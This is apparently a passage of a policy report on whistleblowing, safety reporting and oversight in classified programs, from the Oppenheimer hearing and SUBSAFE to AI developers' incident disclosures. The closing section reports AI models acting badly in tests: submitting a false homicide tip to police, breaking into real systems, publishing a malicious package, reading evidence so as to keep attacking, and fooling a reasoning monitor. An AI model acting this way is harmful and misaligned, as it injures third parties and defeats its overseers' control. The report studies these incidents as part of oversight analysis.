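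The Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953. The following spring a three-member board questioned him about his old Communist associations, a false story he had told security officers in 1943, and his advice on the hydrogen bomb. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission then ruled against him four to one, citing his associations and character rather than his advice. Oppenheimer remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study but lost his place in secret government work. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the decision because the process had been unfair.

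Other scientists had little reason to trust the commission's distinction between Oppenheimer's character and his advice, because the board had examined both. Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, told the board that it should not judge a man for expressing strong opinions, and hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos protested. It is harder to establish whether later advisers became more cautious. Isidor Rabi, who had opposed the crash program to build the hydrogen bomb and testified for Oppenheimer, remained an influential adviser. Hans Bethe, who had also defended Oppenheimer, joined the president's science committee and argued for a ban on nuclear tests. But both men were famous, and a younger scientist who decided to say nothing would have left no record of that decision.

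### Radiation risk at Livermore

John Gofman ran biomedical research at the Livermore weapons laboratory, where the Atomic Energy Commission had asked him to study the health effects of radioactivity. In 1969 the commission wanted his colleague Arthur Tamplin to rebut a claim that fallout from bomb tests had killed about 400,000 American infants. Tamplin agreed that the figure was far too high, but estimated the true number at about 4,000. Commission officials urged him to publish the criticism without his own estimate, and he refused.

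That October, Gofman and Tamplin told an engineering conference that the federal limit on public exposure was too high. They calculated that if everyone in the country received the permitted average of 0.17 rem a year, about 16,000 more Americans would die of cancer each year. They later doubled the figure and took their case to Congress. The commission replied that hardly anyone received doses near the limit, which was true but did not address whether the limit was safe.

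In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that such exposure would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000, and called the limit unnecessarily high. Gofman and Tamplin were therefore right to want a lower limit, but their final figure was about five times the committee's best estimate. By then the commission had proposed much stricter limits on what power reactors could release.

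Tamplin lost most of his staff, and Gofman lost the commission's funding for his cancer research and left Livermore in 1973. Both men considered this retaliation. Seaborg, who had supervised Gofman's doctorate, chaired the commission during most of the dispute. Gofman and Tamplin's estimates were not secret, so nobody could threaten the two men with prosecution for publishing them. But the commission paid for their research, and few other employers could have given them the same work.

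### Thomas Drake and Trailblazer

In 2001, Thomas Drake became a senior executive at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The agency was paying contractors to build Trailblazer, a system for analyzing digital communications. It had set aside ThinThread, a much cheaper system that its own staff had developed. Drake believed that ThinThread worked better and protected Americans' privacy.

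In September 2002, three retired NSA employees and Diane Roark, who had overseen the NSA for the House intelligence committee, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog. Drake did not sign the complaint, but he gave investigators documents and testimony. The inspector general's report, finished in December 2004, concluded that the NSA might be developing a less capable system that would take longer and cost significantly more. The NSA later abandoned Trailblazer after reportedly spending more than $1 billion. The criticism of Trailblazer was largely right, but ThinThread never ran at full scale, so nobody knows whether it would have done the whole job.

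By 2006 Drake was also in contact with a reporter at *The Baltimore Sun*. He said he gave her nothing classified. FBI agents searched his house in November 2007, and in April 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping classified documents. He faced up to 35 years in prison. In June 2011, days before the trial, the government dropped all the charges, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for misusing an NSA computer. The judge sentenced him to a year of probation and community service, and sharply criticized prosecutors for how long the case had taken. Drake had lost his career and was working in an Apple store.

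The inspector general's report became public only after the prosecution collapsed, and most of it was blacked out. John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues there had helped prosecutors identify Drake as a source for the complaint. If Crane is right, Drake had already put himself at risk by using the approved channel before he spoke to a reporter.

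### Walter Tamosaitis at Hanford

Tamosaitis, whose complaint led to Recommendation 2011-1, worked for URS, a subcontractor to Bechtel at the Hanford waste plant. He led a study of whether jets of air could keep waste mixed in sealed tanks that workers could not enter once the plant was running. If solids settled, flammable hydrogen could build up, or enough plutonium could collect to start a chain reaction. On July 1, 2010, with a deadline to declare the mixing problem solved, he gave managers a list of about 50 unresolved concerns. The next day they removed him from the project.

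The companies said his assignment was already ending. URS moved him to a basement office with little to do, and laid him off in 2013. He complained to the Labor Department and sued, but a judge ruled against him. An appeals court revived the case against URS, which settled in 2015 for $4.1 million without admitting fault.

The mixing problem was real. In 2012 the Energy Department stopped construction on the parts of the plant most affected and spent years on further tests and redesign. Tamosaitis recovered more than most whistleblowers do, but his settlement came five years after his removal. During those years, someone deciding whether to speak up would have seen him sent to a basement office and not yet compensated.

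### Why famous cases mislead

These people are well known because officials ignored or punished them, or because they turned out to be at least partly right. There is no court case or biography about an engineer whose manager quickly fixed the problem, who was wrong, or who said nothing. These five cases therefore can't show how often dissent succeeds or ends a career.

Official figures avoid some of this bias. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) quotes Senator Carl Levin on surveys of federal employees in 1980 and 1983. Of those who knew of fraud, waste or abuse, 70 percent had not reported it. The share who stayed silent because they feared reprisal rose from 20 to 37 percent between the surveys. These figures predate the main whistleblower protection law and do not separate classified work from other work.

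GAO found in 2015 that the Pentagon's inspector general took an average of 526 days to investigate reprisals against military whistleblowers, almost three times the 180-day target. In 2018 *The Daily Beast* reported on an unpublished official review of 190 reprisal complaints at six intelligence agencies. Only one had ended in the complainant's favor, after 742 days.

A rate of one in 190 is very low, but some of the other 189 people may not have suffered reprisals. Some employees file a complaint because they expect to be fired for other reasons, and reprisal is hard to prove. Still, an engineer who knew those odds would not expect the system to protect her.

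### Who may hear a classified warning

An engineer who discovers that a classified safety test was wrong can't lawfully tell outsiders. The officials she can tell, and the law that protects her if she does, depend on who employs her.

| Her employer | Main protection | Who may receive a classified warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilian department outside intelligence** | Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 | An inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel or an official the agency has designated; Congress in limited cases |
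| **Intelligence agency** | 2012 directive, which Congress made law in 2014 | An inspector general, then the congressional intelligence committees |
| **Contractor to an intelligence agency** | Laws of 2014 and 2018 | The same as for the agency's employees |
| **Contractor to another agency** | Contractor law of 2013 | An inspector general, Congress or other listed officials, if they may see the information |
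| **Armed forces** | Military whistleblower law | An inspector general, the chain of command or Congress, under security rules |

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most civilian federal employees who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It excludes everyone in the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. An engineer on an Energy Department AI project could therefore have stronger rights than one doing the same job at the NSA.

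The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave intelligence staff a route to Congress but no protection from reprisal. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) explains that an employee first takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects or misreports it, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first notify the head of the agency and follow that person's security instructions. No court can review how officials handle the complaint.

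An urgent concern must involve a serious problem in an intelligence activity and can't be a difference of opinion about public policy. That definition fits a report of illegal surveillance better than a report of a faulty AI test. A manager could say that whether to release a model despite an uncertain test result is a policy decision. The act may not apply at all if the project doesn't do intelligence work.

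Officials have also disagreed about who decides whether a complaint is urgent enough to go to Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump from Congress, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment, and Congress later gave inspectors general sole authority over what counts as urgent. Even so, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, still had not reached Congress about eight months after it was filed, partly because officials could not agree on how to share such highly classified material. Gabbard's office called the complaint baseless.

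Intelligence whistleblowers had a way to report to Congress before they had protection from reprisal. In 2012 President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19, which barred agencies from punishing intelligence employees for using the approved channels. Congress put protections into law in 2014 and extended them to intelligence contractors in 2018. According to DeVine, these protections don't cover personal grievances, policy disputes or disclosures to the media.

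A separate law covers employees of other contractors. It began as a pilot program in 2013, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. The University of Alabama's *Notice of Federal Whistleblower Protections* says employees can report to government officials or to their own managers who are responsible for investigating misconduct. If a company retaliates, the agency can order a remedy. The company then has 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court, and the Justice Department or the whistleblower can ask a court to enforce it, according to the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Federal Contractor and Grantee Whistleblowing*.

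A bill in Congress would close an important gap by protecting contractors from reprisals ordered by federal officials. FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* reported that the version the House passed in July 2026 excludes intelligence contractors. The House debated the Senate's bill on November 30 but postponed the vote after a member objected that too few colleagues were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

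Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it is unclear how much existing law would protect staff in a government AI project. Contractors would have to show a substantial and specific danger, which is difficult when experts disagree about how likely an AI risk is. An engineer who said a test had missed something might have no proof of danger, because the test had missed it.

### Who controls a clearance

An agency can end a career in classified work without firing the employee. Staff in a secret program need a security clearance to do their jobs, and the agency that grants it can revoke it. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* that the board hearing federal employment appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance.

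The 2012 directive barred agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure. An employee can appeal within the agency and then ask a panel of inspectors general to review the case. But the agency wins if it shows that it would probably have made the same decision without the disclosure, and the panel can only recommend a remedy. POGO's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* calls protections without independent enforcement "toothless".

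In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. In the order, Trump accused Krebs of abusing his authority. He also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, where Krebs worked. A state AI project would depend on cleared contractors, and a company that could lose its clearances because of one employee would have reason to discourage dissent.

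### Inspectors general since 2025

Inspectors general receive complaints under most of these laws, so staff need to believe that inspectors general are independent. On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the eight inspectors general who had sued, reasoning that Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

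That month Hegseth told senior officers that the Pentagon's complaint system had been weaponized, and promised to end anonymous complaints. Slow investigations can indeed stall the careers of innocent officers, but anonymity matters most to people whose bosses can have their clearances revoked.

The offices still operate, and the president has been filling vacancies. At the start of December 2026 a Senate committee was due to consider nominees for the inspector general posts at four agencies, including the Interior and Education departments, whose inspectors general he had dismissed almost two years earlier. In June the House passed an anti-fraud bill that many Democrats opposed, partly because they feared it would give the administration more influence over inspectors general (Newhouse 2026, *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence*).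 None of this shows that any particular office has buried a complaint. But an engineer has to decide whether to trust the office before she knows how it will treat her, and the dismissals give her a reason for doubt.

The administration has also considered much wider use of nondisclosure agreements for federal employees. Virginia Democrats responded with a bill that would let whistleblowers sue if an agency disciplined them for breaking one (Wagner, 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*). Since 2012, these agreements have had to include a statement of whistleblower rights, but nervous employees may remember the penalties better than those rights.

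### Laws written for AI

Most American laws protecting private-sector whistleblowers cover reports of particular kinds of lawbreaking, and many AI dangers are not illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, it is unclear whether any federal law would have protected her.

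California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It protects frontier developers' employees who are responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a violation of the act or a danger of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They may report to managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities. However, the act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, and a state law can't authorize anyone to reveal federal secrets. The act might still protect an engineer at a private company who raised a classified concern with a cleared manager, but it would not protect a federal employee.

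Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect people who report security flaws in AI systems, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that it would also cover former employees and independent contractors. The bill went to a Senate committee and had not become law by August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes.

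The federal bill would cover more people than SB 53 and would not require them to predict a catastrophe. But a law against retaliation does not permit anyone to disclose secrets. Staff on classified AI work would still have to find an official authorized to hear the warning. If the government revoked a clearance, a remedy against the employer might not restore it.

The European Union's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, and protection for people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act took effect in August 2026. But the act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and the EU's whistleblower directive leaves the protection of classified information to other laws. A developer that sells the same model to the public and to an army would still have to follow the act for the model's civilian use.

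### The government's case for limits

Governments have good reasons to restrict who hears classified warnings. An employee may see one problem clearly without knowing what else a disclosure would reveal. If a test report explains how an AI model broke into a network, publishing it could help an attacker repeat the method before anyone fixes the flaw. Dissenters can also be wrong, and officials can't take back a secret once it is public.

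The restrictions also reflect a compromise that Congress accepted. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Whistleblowers* explains that lawmakers gave intelligence staff access to Congress only through the intelligence committees, to balance Congress's need for information against security. DeVine adds that making those channels trustworthy also helps protect secrets, because people who believe they can report safely are more likely to use the approved route, while those who don't may leak instead.

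These reasons better support keeping secrets from the public than from cleared overseers. Franck, Szilard and the people who complained about Trailblazer all went to officials who could lawfully hear them. Acting on the Trailblazer complaint, at least, could have saved a great deal of money without revealing anything to a foreign government.

A November 2026 executive order requires federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged, according to Higham (2026) in *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*. Companies that refuse could lose their contracts. The order says that the executive branch has a "compelling interest in its confidential information" and accuses some congressional leaders of harassing contractors. Tillipman (2026), in *Trump’s new contractor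 executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority*, argues that companies must choose between a threat to their survival and possible contempt proceedings.

The order is directed at companies answering requests from Congress, not at employees who volunteer a warning, and courts may limit it. But an AI company that had to clear its answers with the White House would be less likely to encourage its engineers to speak to Congress on their own.

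## Secret military programs that kept reporting their errors

The US Navy runs two secretive programs with very good safety records. SUBSAFE protects submarines from flooding, and Naval Reactors builds and oversees the nuclear plants that power them. The two programs are the best evidence that secrecy and military command don't necessarily ruin safety.

Submarine programs provide less evidence about coercion than about secrecy, because submariners volunteer for submarine duty and the civilian engineers and shipyard workers who design and repair the vessels can quit. Sailors, however, can't resign in the middle of an enlistment and can go to prison for deserting.

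### SUBSAFE

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off the northeastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best explanation. A pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room, where spray short-circuited electrical equipment. The reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air probably froze and blocked the pipes.

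During *Thresher*'s last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints, on condition that the work did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent of those were substandard, which suggested that more than 400 joints in the whole submarine might be bad. The shipyard recorded the problem, but the submarine went to sea with most of its joints untested.

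The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after the sinking. The program covers only the structures, systems and components that keep a submarine watertight or help it recover from flooding. Engineers mark these parts on diagrams, and the line around them is the certification boundary. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

Work inside the boundary counts only if it has objective quality evidence, such as a weld form or test record signed by the person who did the work. Sullivan said that without this evidence there is no basis for certification, "no matter who did the work or ...". The Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. Under a similar rule, the AI project in the earlier example could not have used its score of zero out of 12 until someone had signed for the test settings, including the time limit. The signer might still have missed the error, but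 an auditor would have had a record to check.

Three separate offices take part in certification. The program manager handles cost, schedule, and compliance. The technical authority sets the requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. The safety office audits the work on individual submarines and at the organizations that build and repair them, including Navy headquarters. Any of the three can stop a certification until someone resolves the problem.

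Every year, staff watch a video about *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Many designers and senior managers also join sea trials, so a manager who ignores a bad weld may be aboard when it fails. This gives managers a stronger reason to want bad news than a threat of prosecution easily could.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes, an average of one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. *Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE-certified, but Sullivan said the evidence indicated that SUBSAFE would not have prevented its loss. The cause remains disputed.

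This comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the earlier losses involved small, primitive submarines or happened during the Second World War. From the end of that war to 1963, the Navy lost three submarines, or about one every six years. *Cochino* sank after battery explosions and *Stickleback* after a collision, so only *Thresher* was clearly the kind of loss SUBSAFE exists to prevent. Even at that postwar rate, the Navy would have lost about seven submarines in the following 40 years instead of one. In 2005 *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the pressure hull held and the submarine reached the surface.

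The program has had serious lapses. In the mid-1980s, reviewers found that people had grown complacent and were treating standards as goals. The Navy had begun investigating before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, and the explosion made the review more urgent. The Navy therefore noticed the decline in its own secretive program without first losing another submarine.

Signed records can also be false. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines. The Navy missed this for three decades, until a colleague training to replace her noticed suspicious results. The steel is not known to have caused an accident, but a system that relies on signed records needs someone to repeat the measurements occasionally.

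### Naval Reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan preserved the director's powers in an executive order, which Congress later made law. The director now serves an eight-year term and holds positions in both the Navy and the Energy Department. *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science* (Bowman, 2003) describes a job that covers everything from research and reactor design to operating procedures, training and disposal.

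This arrangement avoids one of the problems behind Chernobyl, where the reactor's designers and operators belonged to different ministries. A Navy crew that finds a design flaw reports it to an organization that can change both the design and the operating rules.

Much of the reporting goes directly to the director. NASA (2003) found that the heads of the program's field offices wrote to him every two weeks. Captains of nuclear-powered ships wrote every three months, or monthly during maintenance. The director also received a copy of each technical letter that headquarters staff proposed to send. If engineers could not agree on a decision, those who objected wrote a dissent, and the director heard both sides.

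Staff at nine training and test reactors on land had filed about 12,000 event reports by the time congressional auditors examined the program in 1991. The auditors read more than 1,700 of them and found mostly minor problems, such as blown fuses and loose wires. After an event, managers quickly gathered the people involved to establish what had happened, without assigning blame.

Contractors also had less reason to hide failures because the program's main contracts paid a fixed fee with no performance bonus.

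Most of Naval Reactors' technical requirements are classified, but qualified outsiders can still check its work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, reviews classified safety analyses for new designs. Congressional auditors from the GAO had unrestricted access for 14 months, and their report, *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1991), found no evidence of unsafe radiological operations at the sites they examined. The program also publishes information about worker safety, most recently in the *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026).

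By 2003 the Naval Reactors program had accumulated about 5,400 years of reactor operation without what it counted as a reactor accident. That is an outstanding record, but it excludes the submarine *Thresher*, whose reactor shutdown left the crew without propulsion. Much of the evidence about daily practice also comes from the program itself, and one of its officials helped check NASA's description of that practice.

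Careful selection and training did not eliminate dishonesty. In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on qualification exams at a reactor training site in South Carolina, where the cheating had gone undetected for at least seven years. Unlike the cheating at Malmstrom, it was discovered because a sailor who was offered the answers reported it.

Rickover was a notoriously harsh boss, so people can apparently still bring bad news to a leader they fear if they expect worse treatment for hiding it. But the system puts great trust in one person. Dissent that reaches the director helps only if he is willing to change his mind, and a bad director could do lasting damage in an eight-year term.

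### Authority on the flight deck

Aircraft carriers show how military command can work when there is no time for written communication. In the 1980s Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, went to sea to study carrier flight operations. In a 1987 article, they described young crews with high turnover who launched and landed aircraft in quick succession on a crowded deck.

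The crews followed rank in routine matters, but when operations became intense, whoever knew most about the problem often made the decisions. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flights if he saw a danger. His superiors might later question his judgment, but they would not punish him for a mistaken warning, and they might publicly praise him for a correct one.

Crews had to learn the habits that the researchers admired. Military command alone does not explain those habits, because the Navy already had it in the 1960s, when fires on three carriers killed more than 200 people.

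The carrier studies helped found the "high reliability" school, whose more optimistic theory of accidents Sagan tested and found less convincing. Other critics object that the school's researchers picked organizations already known for good performance and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed. Nancy Leveson and her colleagues argued in 2009 that a carrier in peacetime can postpone flights when conditions are bad, so safety conflicts with its mission less than in many organizations.

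Crew members on a flight deck can see many of each other's mistakes, so the studies better support the claim that a strict hierarchy can let junior staff stop work than the claim that it can uncover hidden errors. La Porte himself later called organizational culture a "slippery concept" in a NASA history volume, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing a good record to culture alone.

### Safety privilege in military aviation

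After a serious crash, the Air Force holds two investigations because its aims conflict. It needs witnesses to be candid so it can prevent another accident, but it may also need evidence for discipline, lawsuits or the families of the dead.

Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* explains how the Air Force separates safety investigations from legal ones. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality. Its report puts the facts in one part, and the protected testimony and the board's deliberations in another. A separate legal board receives the facts but not the protected part, and its report is public. The U.S. Code's *Treatment of reports of aircraft accident investigations* also distinguishes between the two. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that freedom of information law did not require the Air Force to release confidential safety testimony. Danish pilots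 lacked such protection in 1997, when their regulator had to reveal what they had reported.

This safety privilege is narrower than immunity. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *USMC Ground Mishap Investigation Course*, investigators may promise it only when they need to do so to get a witness to cooperate, and they must make each promise explicitly and document it. The promise covers what the witness tells the safety investigator, but not the same information given to someone else. A pilot can therefore admit an error in confidence and still face punishment if the legal board finds other evidence of it.

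Recent accident figures show that this protection is not enough to keep aviation safe. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) published Pentagon data on Class A mishaps, which involve a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or at least $2.5 million in damage. Their rate rose 55 percent, from 1.30 per 100,000 flight hours in 2020 to 2.02 in 2024. The Navy was an exception to this rise, but its numbers then worsened. *Navy Class A Aviation Mishaps Reach Decade High* (Walsh, 2026) reported 16 such mishaps in fiscal 2026, the most since 2014.

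Better reporting is unlikely to explain the increase, because a destroyed aircraft is hard to hide. Inflation may explain a little of it, since the same damage is now more likely to exceed the $2.5 million threshold. Safety privilege was in place throughout, so it probably did not cause the rise. Nobody can tell from these figures how many more accidents there would have been without it.

A better explanation may be that the services did too little with what they knew. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety visited units and found chronic fatigue, which it blamed on the pace of operations. In 2020 its vice chairman, Richard Healing, told reporters that the services had not collected and analyzed all the data they could, according to Defense Daily. Confidential interviews can explain individual crashes, but the services still have to compare hundreds of crashes and give exhausted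 crews more rest.

Privilege can also keep lessons from people who could demand changes. The Washington Examiner's *Elizabeth Warren demands answers after uptick in lethal military aircraft crashes* describes an amendment to the 2026 defense bill that requires the Pentagon to give Congress summaries of the causes identified in its safety reports. These summaries could share the lessons without revealing who said what.

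In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The Army's report identified two broken radio transmissions as the key factor, because they left the helicopter crew without critical details from air traffic control (Shepardson (2026), in *US Army report cites systematic failures in 2025 helicopter and jet collision*). But warnings about the route had accumulated for years. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, said, "For years, no one listened" (Kime (2026), in *FAA, Army failures contributed to fatal DC air collision, report finds*). The board faulted both the Army and the civilian aviation regulator, so neither military command nor secrecy can fully explain why nobody acted.

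### How an open agency lost *Columbia*

NASA also failed to act on a warning, even though it is a civilian agency that does most of its work in public. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers decided they were unnecessary. *Columbia* broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

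The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that managers had treated the foam strike as a maintenance problem long before anyone had analyzed it. NASA told the board that any employee could halt an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that the agency did not work this way in practice. NASA had an anonymous reporting system, but dissenters still had difficulty getting their views to senior managers.

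The board compared NASA unfavorably with SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors. Since 1996 Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the *Challenger* accident, while NASA had made little use of its own accidents to train new engineers and managers. SUBSAFE separated technical authority from the people responsible for the schedule, whereas the shuttle program controlled both its engineering and its safety work. The shuttle program's budget had also lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade.

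The board also praised the Aerospace Corporation, an independent organization whose checks before Air Force launches it credited with reducing engineering errors. The board put the failure rate at 2.9 percent for the rockets checked this way and 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The commercial rockets may have been newer or less proven, so independent checking may not explain the whole difference.

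The board chose its comparison programs because they were successful, and the shuttle was a more experimental vehicle than a submarine, so the comparison can't show that secrecy helped the Navy. But it does show that being open to the public does not ensure that managers will listen to their engineers. Openness was valuable after the accident, when the board published a detailed criticism of NASA within seven months.

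### What the successes share

The successful programs have several things in common, but the evidence for some of these conditions is much stronger than for others.

| Condition | Where it appears | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Informed insiders** | SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors, carriers | Fairly good; Oak Ridge's mistakes show the danger of withholding basic knowledge |
| **Independent authority to stop work** | SUBSAFE; missing in the shuttle program | Moderate; Naval Reactors uses a different arrangement |
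| **Protected reports** | Military aviation; no-blame reviews at Naval Reactors | Good for getting reports, mainly because of civil aviation; weak for preventing accidents |
| **Known failure modes** | SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors, carriers | Untested, because no success here lacked them |
| **Stable funding** | SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors; missing in the shuttle program | Weak, because it rests on very few cases |

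SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors belong to the same Navy, and SUBSAFE borrowed some of its approach from Rickover's program. Their successes are therefore less persuasive together than those of two programs that had developed separately.

SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors also handle independence differently. SUBSAFE's safety office can stop a certification, but the safety section at Naval Reactors has no special veto. Engineers from each relevant specialty must agree to a decision, and the director settles disputes. Inspectors at its shipyards and training sites can stop unsafe work on the spot. The useful feature may therefore be that someone who is not judged on the schedule can stop the work, whichever office that person works in.

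Stable funding plausibly helps because money troubles encourage managers to cut checks and rush work. The military aviation commission also asked for steadier budgets. But the shuttle program differed from the Navy programs in too many ways for its budget cuts to prove this. Sullivan also worried in 2003 that staff cuts were threatening the Navy's technical oversight too.

Knowing how the system can fail may be the hardest condition for AI programs to reproduce. The Navy knew that seawater must stay out of a submarine and that a reactor must not overheat, so it could decide which parts to inspect and what to measure. Even so, it changed SUBSAFE's criteria 37 times in the first 11 years. Engineers can't yet identify which parts of a frontier AI model must not fail.

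## How AI developers report errors now, and what governments have changed

AI developers often discover failures later, by searching transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. How quickly they find a failure and whom they tell is the baseline for judging what government control would change. Anthropic published the most detailed accounts in 2026, so much of the evidence concerns one company that chose to disclose.

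### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented tasks on randomly selected web pages and performed them. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model filled it in, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that staff had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions."

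The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the fake murder tip "unacceptable". Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The error had gone unnoticed for 72 days, and the company took another nine to report it. A rule requiring faster notification could have saved about a week. The police had not noticed the tip either, because their website had marked it as spam, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains.

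When Anthropic found out, it shut down the test and added a check to future ones. On October 9 it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also described models exploiting a basic software flaw on a server and getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. The company notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organizations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

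This was a fairly candid report of embarrassing behavior, but Anthropic could not have kept that behavior secret. The police already knew about it and issued their own statement the same day.

### Incidents the first search missed

Anthropic had reported more serious incidents on July 30. In three security exercises, Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to other organizations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

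The July report was incomplete. Anthropic acknowledged on September 9 that its search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a group of exercises with internet access. Staff found that group in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth break-in, which dated from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Gathering evidence for an outside investigation had therefore exposed an error before the investigation had properly begun.

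The September report also withdrew part of the July explanation. Based on the models' written reasoning, Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they took them for part of a simulation. Researchers then reran the Mythos 5 exercise from various points, with changes that made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing, and said it should not have made such strong claims in July. The correction took six weeks, compared with six years for the international correction of the Soviet account of Chernobyl, though Anthropic had much less to lose.

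Two findings from this investigation matter for any project that relies on AI to find errors. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. And a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Other safeguards did better in the same tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a human, who then has to decide what to do, like the engineer who finds the faulty time limit.

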